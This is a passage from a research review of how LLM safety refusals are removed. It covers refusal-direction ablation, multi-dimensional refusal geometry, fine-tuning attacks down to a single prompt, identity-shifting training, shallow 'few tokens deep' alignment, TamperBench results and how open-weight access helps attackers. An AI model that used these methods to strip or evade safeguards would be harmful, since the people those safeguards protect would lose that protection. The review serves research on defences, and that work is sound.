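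| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a large difference to Llama 2 and very little to Qwen. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, whereas Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. This wording alone does not seem to explain the difference, because when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, attack success rates barely fell, to 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B.

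Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% (standard deviation 23.3 points) and the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts.

The last column applies to an attacker with the weights, who can leave out the system prompt. With the prompt, Llama 2 kept much of its ability to refuse after losing the direction, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. But Arditi and colleagues computed the direction without a system prompt, so it may not capture whatever the prompt adds.

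The edit also compares well with attacks that alter the prompt. One of the best in HarmBench computes a separate string of characters to append to each harmful request. It succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2 7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B, where the single edit worked about as well.

All these figures depend on automatic judges. The earlier test with 100 requests used two. One searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the other, Meta's Llama Guard 2, classified the answer as safe or unsafe. The two can disagree. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it isn't, which was neither a refusal nor harmful. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a standard refusal but then gave the requested outline.

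In Llama-3 8B, refusal phrases appeared in 1% of answers after ablation, but Llama Guard 2 still rated 15% of answers as safe, compared with 97% before ablation. At least 14 of the 100 answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still rated safe. Counting refusal phrases alone would have overstated the effect, although it was very large by either measure.

Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, collects evidence on how well such judges agree with human ones. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, phrase matching scored 0.37, the safety classifier WildGuard 0.61, and language models trained specifically as judges about 0.81. In another comparison, phrase matching stayed within 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge on six unmodified models. Young suggests that the large errors may arise only in modified models, which are the ones researchers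 on this subject need to measure.

### What does the direction represent?

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction after its effect. They acknowledge that it could represent something else, such as harm or danger, or may not match any concept people have a word for.

Their tests on base models suggest that part of the refusal mechanism predates safety training. They took the direction from a chat model and measured how strongly it appeared in the activations of the corresponding base model. In all four pairs they examined, it was strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. Safety training may therefore have connected an existing signal to refusal.

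In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. The two are hard to separate in ordinary data because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The researchers therefore studied harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused.

Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the model encodes harmfulness first and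 refusal slightly later.

Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from each place, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. On Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they couldn't tell from refusals alone whether the two directions did different things.

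The researchers devised a task in which a model that recognises harm should respond with agreement. They showed the model a harmless question, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the question could cause harm. A model normally answers "No", but adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

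The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because only pushing the model towards refusal would make "No" more likely. The second is less conclusive, because the refusal direction might leave that judgement unchanged, or it might change the judgement while also making "No" more likely.

The distinction helps explain how some jailbreaks work. Arditi and colleagues studied a seemingly nonsensical string that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. Appending it to a request reduced activity along the refusal direction to roughly the level of a harmless request, whereas random strings of the same length did not. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This was one string on one small model, but Zhao and colleagues found that several jailbreaks on other models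 also suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal as well.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar gap in languages with less training data, where activations can register harm too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

A jailbreak and an ablation can thus interfere with the same refusal signal. When that signal fails, a provider can still read the harmfulness signal and block the request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this. On Qwen2 7B, it caught 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on jailbreaks that used a fixed template, catching 53.5% against 91.4%.

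### Concept cones and independent directions

Difference-in-means produces one direction at a given layer and token, so it can't be used to find out whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for others by optimisation in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They started from a random vector and repeatedly adjusted it until adding it caused refusal and erasing it prevented refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

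They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take n refusal directions b₁, …, bₙ at right angles to one another. The cone they span contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ,

where none of the λ values is negative and at least one is positive. Negative values would point away from refusal. With n = 2, the cone is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. If any direction in the wedge can control refusal, researchers who each find a different one may all be right.

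Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Cones with more dimensions contained more directions that worked poorly, particularly in smaller models.

Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Erasing one early in a model may change what later layers compute and so weaken the other, and the researchers observed this. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions u and v count as representationally independent if erasing either leaves the other just as strongly present at every layer:

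cos(x, u) = cos(x with v erased, u), and the same with u and v exchanged.

They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, but it took at least four to produce more than erasing the single difference-in-means direction did.

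This is persuasive evidence that refusal has more than one dimension, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses all of them, since an optimiser may find ways to control a model that have no role in its normal operation. The researchers partly addressed this by constructing text that suppressed one of the independent directions, and that text jailbroke the model 36% of the time. They also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding truly separate mechanisms.

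Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety training shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B. They found that one dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller directions at right angles to it represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and these strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablation became much less effective when it left out the main direction. Adding the main direction to Qwen 3 8B caused refusal. Adding the second caused only some refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and adding the next three did almost nothing. According to the paper, an implementation mistake could be responsible.

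### Do different reasons for refusing have different directions?

Models also decline requests that are too vague, ask for something they can't do, or seem harmful but aren't. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

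Adding any of the directions had a surprisingly similar effect. The model refused more harmful requests, and its refusals of harmless ones rose in step. The main difference was in the wording of the refusals, which stated that the model was not human under one direction and that the request was unclear under another.

Part of this similarity arises because the steering was strong enough to leave little room for differences. At the strengths used for the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones under every direction. Joad and colleagues also tested lower strengths and report that the categories followed the same overall trade-off, though some saturated more slowly.

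Erasing the direction for a single category often removed few refusals on a mixed set of requests. In Gemma, erasing any one of these directions removed at most 14.1% of refusals. But erasing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen.

Joad and colleagues also say that erasing a direction for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, while 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories remained. That is hard to reconcile with the mixed set, where erasing the same kind of direction removed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma. Differences between the test sets may explain some of the gap.

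To explain the common effect, the researchers broke the activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a larger number of features specific to one or a few kinds. Geometrically different directions can have similar effects because they all draw on the shared core.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reach a similar view by comparing pairs of closely matched questions. A model might decline to give a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and the number is private. The directions for these two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, and the differences became clearer in later layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for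 it. Most of their evidence comes from reading the model's activations, which is consistent with that order but doesn't prove it.

Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may be more varied than refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measured how many dimensions were needed to explain 80% of the variation in activations, and found that the mistaken refusals needed substantially more. An edit aimed at one or two directions might therefore leave some of them in place.

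### Representing refusal and removing it

A model can represent refusal along more dimensions than an attacker has to erase. For example, a model might refuse when a + b exceeds 4, where a and b are an activation's components along two perpendicular directions. A harmful request has a = 3 and b = 3, so the model refuses. Erasing either direction lowers the total to 3, and the model answers. Adding 5 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request with a = b = 0. Each direction therefore passes both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, but the attacker needs to erase only one.

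If a model instead refused when either a or b was greater than 2, erasing one direction would leave the other at 3, which is still enough for a refusal, so the attacker would have to erase both.

Most of the evidence on safety refusals resembles the first model. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added or erased one, two, three or five directions to find when extra directions stopped helping. One direction was enough to cause or suppress safety refusals, even when the prompt also told the model to refuse harmful requests. Different methods produced different directions that worked about equally well, as one would expect if refusal occupies a cone.

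However, Wang and colleagues could not reliably control refusals that came from an instruction to decline everything, even with five directions, and the direction for safety refusals had little effect on them. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that some non-safety refusals survive, but those refusals offer little protection against misuse. Someone seeking help with a weapon need not include an instruction to refuse, and has no reason to mind if the model still declines vague questions.

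Young's review of the dispute also notes that an attacker may not need to remove more than one direction, even if refusal is represented in several dimensions. Young cites work by Piras and colleagues in which erasing several directions worked better than erasing one, and Wollschläger and colleagues saw an advantage from removing several in Gemma 2 2B. But removing one could still be enough for most requests, even if removing several works better.

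Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the results may not hold for newer and larger ones. A developer could try to train a model more like the second example, with several directions that can each cause refusal alone. An attacker could erase them all with the same kind of projection, but this might make the model less competent. In Qwen 2.5 3B, erasing three or more directions at once began to make the answers incoherent.

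## How little further training does it take to undo safety training?

An attacker with the weights can remove refusals by training the model a little more, without knowing anything about refusal directions. In 2023, training on ten examples was enough to undo most of the safety training of a leading commercial model, and by 2026 researchers could do it by training on a single prompt. Harmless training data can weaken refusal too, so people who adapt a model for ordinary work may damage its safeguards without meaning to.

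### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning repeats on a small scale what developers do in post-training. Each example pairs a prompt x with a desired answer made up of the tokens y₁, …, yₖ. Software measures how improbable that answer is under the model's current weights:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)].

It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect L, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers L. Each repetition, called a gradient step, makes the desired answers more likely. L contains no term for safety, so nothing protects the model's refusals if they conflict with the examples.

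Training on some words in an answer changes the model much more than training on others. A model derives each token's probability from a score, and training pushes up the desired token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a model that is about to refuse gives the first word of a helpful answer a probability of 0.01, the push on that word is 0.99. Further into the answer, the model may already give the right word a probability of 0.9, because the answer is under way and its earlier training covered the subject, so the push is only 0.1.

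This helps explain how a small change can remove refusal and leave other abilities in place. The model usually has the knowledge already, so an attacker only has to train it to answer.

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. A matrix of weights W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. A B with ten columns and an A with ten rows together hold 80,000, or 0.5% as many.

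### From 100 examples to one

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported the best-known early experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and Llama-2 7B Chat, directly, on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They tested both models on 330 other requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 5.

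| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples weakened its safeguards nearly as much as fine-tuning on more examples did, and cost less than $0.20. On Llama 2, the ten-example attack took five gradient steps. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of examples in safety training. None of the test requests were in the fine-tuning data, so the models had learned to comply in general rather than just memorising a few answers.

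Qi and colleagues also wrote ten training examples that contained no harmful content but gave the model a new identity as a completely obedient assistant. This identity-shifting attack raised the share of top-rated harmful answers from zero to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama 2. Before the training, the instructions that introduced the new identity had mostly failed to get past either model's safeguards.

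Other groups attacked open-weight models in the same year. Yang and colleagues also trained models on harmful requests and answers. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat 70B, which has ten times as many weights as the Llama model in the table.

*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training data to one prompt. The Microsoft team tested 15 open-weight models with 7 billion to 20 billion weights. They scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of the model's ordinary abilities that survived. Training on a single prompt scored 79% on average, compared with 81% for a full set of harmful prompts and 69% for abliteration. The abliterated models were versions that other people had published, so a more careful abliteration might have scored higher.

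The prompt was fairly mild and came from a single category of harm, but training on it raised the attack success rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 13% to 93% on a test covering 44 categories.

### Losing safety by accident

Qi and colleagues also trained the two models on public collections of everyday instructions and answers, as an ordinary customer might. Training on one of these, Alpaca, raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on another, Dolly, raised the rates slightly less. Training Llama 2 to answer questions about images raised its rate slightly more, from zero to 18.8%. The deliberate attacks had caused far larger increases than any of these. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into Alpaca reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

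Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model might gradually forget its safety training as it learns other things, or training it to be more helpful might conflict directly with training it to refuse.

*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026, supports the second explanation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 everyday examples left its harmfulness score practically unchanged, at 1.00 compared with 1.01 before. The researchers then reworded the requests in four ways, keeping the original harmless answers. Before this training, the model refused between 6% and 88% of the requests, depending on the rewording. The more often it had refused them, the more harmful it became after training. Learning to answer harmless requests it would have refused apparently taught the model to refuse less in general.

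That result suggests that two equally benign datasets can have very different effects, depending on how much of each the model would originally have refused. It doesn't rule out forgetting, which might take more than 100 examples.

The damage can also be easy to miss if a model is tested only with plainly worded harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Llama 2 that others had adapted for medicine, law and finance. All three refused all 100 such requests. But the medical version answered 28.8% of harmful medical requests, and an automated jailbreak succeeded 31% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. Some of this weakness may predate the fine-tuning, since jailbreaks also work on the original Llama 2.

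### Is safety training only a few words deep?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading explanation for why so little training is enough. It argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Once those tokens begin a refusal, even a model without safety training would continue it.

The base model Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same change reduced the rate for the Gemma 7B base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

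To find out whether developers' training really does this, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. They gave both the same harmful request and the same partial harmful answer, and compared the probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

which sums over every possible next token v. Here p(v) is the chat model's probability for v and q(v) is the base model's, and D is zero if the two models agree completely. D was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had hardly changed how the models would continue a harmful answer that had already begun.

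The training methods help explain this pattern. Example answers written by people rarely start by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. When developers instead reward a model for its own good answers, a model that always refuses at once never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training never penalizes what it would have written there.

Qi, Panda and colleagues then trained Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest on the early tokens, and the model's probabilities changed most there.

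What the researchers observed could coincide with the loss of safety without causing it. So they repeated the attacks with a tight limit on how far training could shift the probabilities of the first five tokens, and a much looser limit for later tokens.

| Attack | Model | Attack success rate, ordinary training | Attack success rate, first five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2 7B Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% |
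| 100 harmful examples | Gemma 1.1 7B | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity shifting | Llama-2 7B Chat | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Identity shifting | Gemma 1.1 7B | 83.6% | 9.1% |

This is strong evidence that these attacks depend on changing the opening of the answer. But the limit works as a defence only if the person running the training applies it. A provider with a fine-tuning API could do so, but an attacker with the weights would leave it out.

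Standard safety training was still shallow in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a common method between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer.

A model's ability to recognise harm does not seem to fade in the same way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took partly written answers, inserted the formatting tokens that normally open a model's turn, and read the activations at those tokens. The longer a harmful answer had become, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. So a model can still represent a request as harmful long after the point where it would normally have refused.

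### Attacks that change more than the opening

Deeper safety training helps, but shallowness doesn't seem to be the only problem. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 to go back to refusing after it had begun a harmful answer. When they supplied the first five tokens of such an answer, the original model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the retrained model. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when they trained it further on harmless data, but training it on harmful examples still undid its safety training.

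An attacker's fine-tuning examples can undo a refusal in the middle of an answer as well as one at the start, because the loss covers every token of the answer. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety training is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

Another way to test the explanation is to start a fine-tuned model's response with the opening of a refusal. If the training changed only the opening, the model should go on to refuse. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3 8B in *No, of course I can!*. Models trained on harmful data still answered 78% of harmful requests, while those trained with two harmless-looking datasets answered 3% and 5%.

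In this experiment, training on harmful examples had therefore changed more than the opening of the answer, while training on harmless-looking ones had not. This is hard to reconcile with the success of protecting five tokens, which also blocked training on harmful examples. The amount of training may explain the difference. Kazdan and colleagues used 5,000 examples, while Qi, Panda and colleagues used 100, and the additional training may have changed the rest of the answer too.

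Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, got a different result from a similar test on Llama-2 7B Chat. They trained one copy on ten harmful examples and another on ten identity-shifting ones. Supplying refusals of up to 50 tokens only cut each copy's unsafe answers by about half, and the identity-shifting copy did worse than the other.

The Llama 3 experiment also tested identity shifting, as one of its two harmless-looking attacks, and a short refusal stopped it almost completely. The two teams used different models, training data and judges, and nobody appears to have repeated either test under the other team's conditions. The few-tokens explanation accounts well for how quickly fine-tuning attacks begin to work, but less reliably for everything they change.

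### What happens to the refusal direction?

Abliteration erases the refusal direction. Fine-tuning might have the same effect by weakening the signal along that direction, rotating the direction itself, or stopping later layers from responding to it. There is evidence for all three, and the mechanism seems to depend on the training data.

Leong and colleagues used difference-in-means to find a harmfulness direction in the original Llama 2, then tested how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in the two attacked copies. In the copy trained on harmful examples, the direction still worked in the middle layers but was much less reliable in the upper ones. In the identity-shifting copy, it worked about as well as in the original model, so that copy apparently still recognised harmful requests but answered them anyway.

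Leong and colleagues conclude that identity shifting moves the activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. They infer this partly from the size of the shift, which was about the same for harmful and harmless requests. The similar sizes fit their conclusion, but they didn't measure the angle.

Both attacks changed the scores for words that commonly open a refusal. The average score for "Sorry" fell by 10.3 after training on harmful examples and by 5.1 after identity shifting. A word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so these drops make "Sorry" about 30,000 and 160 times less likely relative to a word whose score stays the same. Much of the change came from the upper layers, which raised the scores of words that open helpful answers enough to override the refusal signal from the lower layers.

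Later studies recomputed the directions after training. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. As training continued, harmful requests activated the original refusal cone less and less, the cone itself turned away from its starting position, and the attack success rate rose. They argue that this is more specific than ordinary forgetting, although changes that happen together during training need not cause one another.

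*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how far harmful training rotated the harmfulness direction in models that write code. The average rotation was 54.4° (a cosine similarity of 0.58). In five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A protective training method limited the rotation to 20.4° and kept the probability at 0.34–0.77. Refusals were more likely with the smaller rotation, as one would expect if the direction matters.

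Russinovich and colleagues extracted four dimensions associated with refusal from Gemma 2 9B, before and after training it on their single prompt. The two sets differed by an average angle of 29.2°. Before any erasure, the original model refused all 42 harmful requests. Erasing the original dimensions reduced its refusal rate to 28.6%, but erasing the retrained model's dimensions reduced it only to 61.9%. The two sets therefore overlapped but did not match.

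The same training also made another model, Gemma 3 12B, rate problematic requests as less harmful. On a scale from 0 to 9, its average rating for 100 such requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of them got a lower rating. This suggests that the training affected the model's judgement of harm as well as its refusals. Alternatively, training a model to comply may make it less inclined to call a request harmful, even if it represents the harm much as before.

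The best evidence on harmless fine-tuning comes from the medical version of Llama 2. Chhabra and colleagues found that the layer where refusal was most evident added about a quarter less along the refusal direction than the same layer in the original model. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights; earlier layers had changed and were passing it a weaker signal.

They then edited the model's weights to strengthen the original direction on harmful requests, with no further training. The success rate of the automated jailbreak fell from 31% to 6%, and the share of harmful medical requests that the model answered fell from 28.8% to 11.6%. Refusals of harmless requests barely increased. Much of the refusal mechanism must have survived the fine-tuning, since amplifying one signal restored many of the refusals. The repair worked less well on the finance version of Llama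 2, where the jailbreak's success rate fell from 62% to 47%.

### TamperBench

An attacker doesn't need to know which of these changes has taken place, because they can try several kinds of training and keep the most successful result. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models this way in *TAMPERBENCH*, the broadest comparison so far.

They ran nine attacks on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attack. Two attacks trained the model on harmless data, to imitate accidental damage. Six used harmful data, including three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with techniques from jailbreaks. The last attack altered the model's internal representations while it was running, without changing its weights.

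Fine-tuning results depend heavily on the settings, so a defence can look strong because its testers chose poor ones. For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues therefore had software search for better settings over 40 trials. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value.

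Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain training on harmful data averaged 0.82 when it adjusted all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so the choice of harmful attack made fairly little difference. Harmless training also raised harmfulness, though by less, and left the models' abilities mostly intact.

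Mistral 7B Instruct reached one of the highest scores, but it had already scored 0.64 before anyone attacked it, so much of its final score reflects safeguards that were weak to begin with.

The hardened models did little better than the rest. In the worst case, Llama 3 8B scored 0.88 without hardening, compared with 0.87 for a hardened version called CRL. CRL held up better against harmless training, averaging 0.26, while the unhardened model averaged 0.35. Another hardened version, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before the attack it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore come from giving poorer answers, which get lower StrongREJECT scores.

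Post-training that includes safety training does not reliably leave any protection after an attack. Hossain and colleagues attacked base models as well as chat models. For Qwen3 4B, the difference was small. The worst-case score was 0.85 for the chat model and 0.89 for the base model, and the average over the malicious attacks was 0.76 for the chat model and 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the chat models usually ended up slightly more harmful than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers.

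### Why the limit on lost ability matters

Without the limit on lost ability, a search for the most harmful answers can select a badly damaged model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B they found scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. With the limit in place, the score could not fall below about 53%. The judge rated the damaged model's answers as harmful, but a model that has lost so much knowledge may be of little use to an attacker.

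The limit also makes attacks easier to compare. An attack that destroys a model's abilities along with its refusals achieves much less than one that removes only the refusals, even if both get the same harmfulness score.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable check of general ability. When attacks reduced a model's score on it by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. Allowing a 20% loss raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B, and some attackers might accept that loss. The limit is also relative to each model's starting score, so an attacker who starts with TAR only needs to preserve the ability that remained after hardening.

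In one test, Hossain and colleagues used much weaker training, with at most 64 gradient steps and only 2% harmful data. Models hardened with the default settings of two published defences still reached harmfulness scores of 0.39 (Llama 3 8B) and 0.56 (Qwen3 8B). Better settings lowered these scores to 0.22 and 0.07, but full-strength LoRA training still raised the hardened models' scores to at least 0.82.

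Larger models were no harder to attack. After a search of 30 trials, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3 32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-weight versions. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3 32B to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the 8-billion-weight version. The researchers tried only one or two attacks on each larger model, and a wider search could only have raised the worst-case scores.

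## How much of the difference comes from changing the weights, and how much from the provider losing control?

Someone who downloads a model can change its weights, and the provider can no longer monitor, block or patch what they do with it. Most of the attacks in the last two sections relied on both advantages. Escaping the provider's control probably helps an attacker more than editing the weights if the provider has good safeguards outside the model, but editing matters more if the model has only its refusal training. Fine-tuning APIs help separate the two effects, because the weights change while the provider stays in control.

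### What a copy of the weights gives an attacker

The most immediate gain from having the weights is escaping the provider's classifiers. Someone who can only send prompts cannot switch the classifiers off, but can still look for jailbreaks they miss, pick a provider with weaker ones, or ask about a subject they don't cover.

Nobody monitors or bans the user of a private copy either. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual user. After repeated violations, OpenAI can cut off a customer's whole organisation. It also asks business customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which suggests that some try. A prompt-only attacker can therefore dodge some bans, but faces delays and has to open new accounts.

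The developer also can't patch or withdraw a copy that somebody else holds. An attacker who can only send prompts loses a jailbreak once the provider notices and blocks it. For example, Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 in 2023. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but anyone who kept a retrained Llama 2 can still run it.

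An attacker with a copy can try as many attacks as they like, unobserved. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5,

which gives p ≈ 6.7%. A hundred attempts would then succeed 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once may fail for a reason that doesn't go away, but persistence clearly helps.

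An attacker who can only send prompts can also retry, but the provider sees every attempt. Suppose 6.7% of attempts succeed and another 20% end in a ban. The chance of succeeding before the first ban is then 0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.2), or about 25%. An attacker who runs the model offline is limited only by time and computing budget.

The last gain is the ability to edit the weights, which defeats refusal training. An attacker who can only send prompts can't do this, although a jailbreak can suppress the same refusal signal for a single request. A fine-tuning customer has some of this ability. The other four gains come from the provider losing control, and an attacker who has the weights gets them without changing any.

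### Attack times by type of access

The UK AI Security Institute measured how long its experts took to develop universal jailbreaks for open-weight and closed models. They needed about 20 minutes for an open-weight model and about 5 hours for a well-defended closed model. For closed models with weak defences, they needed 10 to 30 minutes, about as long as for the open-weight one.

Keeping the weights private therefore does little by itself to slow an attacker. The extra hours seem to come from safeguards that a provider can add when it hosts a model.

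The institute does not say whether its testers edited the open model's weights. If they used only prompts, editing did not contribute to the gap. If they did edit the weights, the 20 minutes reflects both the editing and the provider's loss of control. The models also differed in other ways.

More recent tests suggest that an attacker may not need to edit an open model. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), safeguards hardly interfered with tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The tests covered cyber skills with legitimate uses, so the models might have refused plainly criminal requests more often.

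Anthropic's results allow a rough estimate of how much each advantage helps an attacker. Its first classifiers cut jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they let through about 5% of the jailbreaks that got past refusal training (0.044 ÷ 0.86). If the classifiers blocked the same share of answers from a model that never refused, an attacker who had only edited the weights would succeed about 5% of the time. An attacker who had only escaped the classifiers would succeed 86% of the time.

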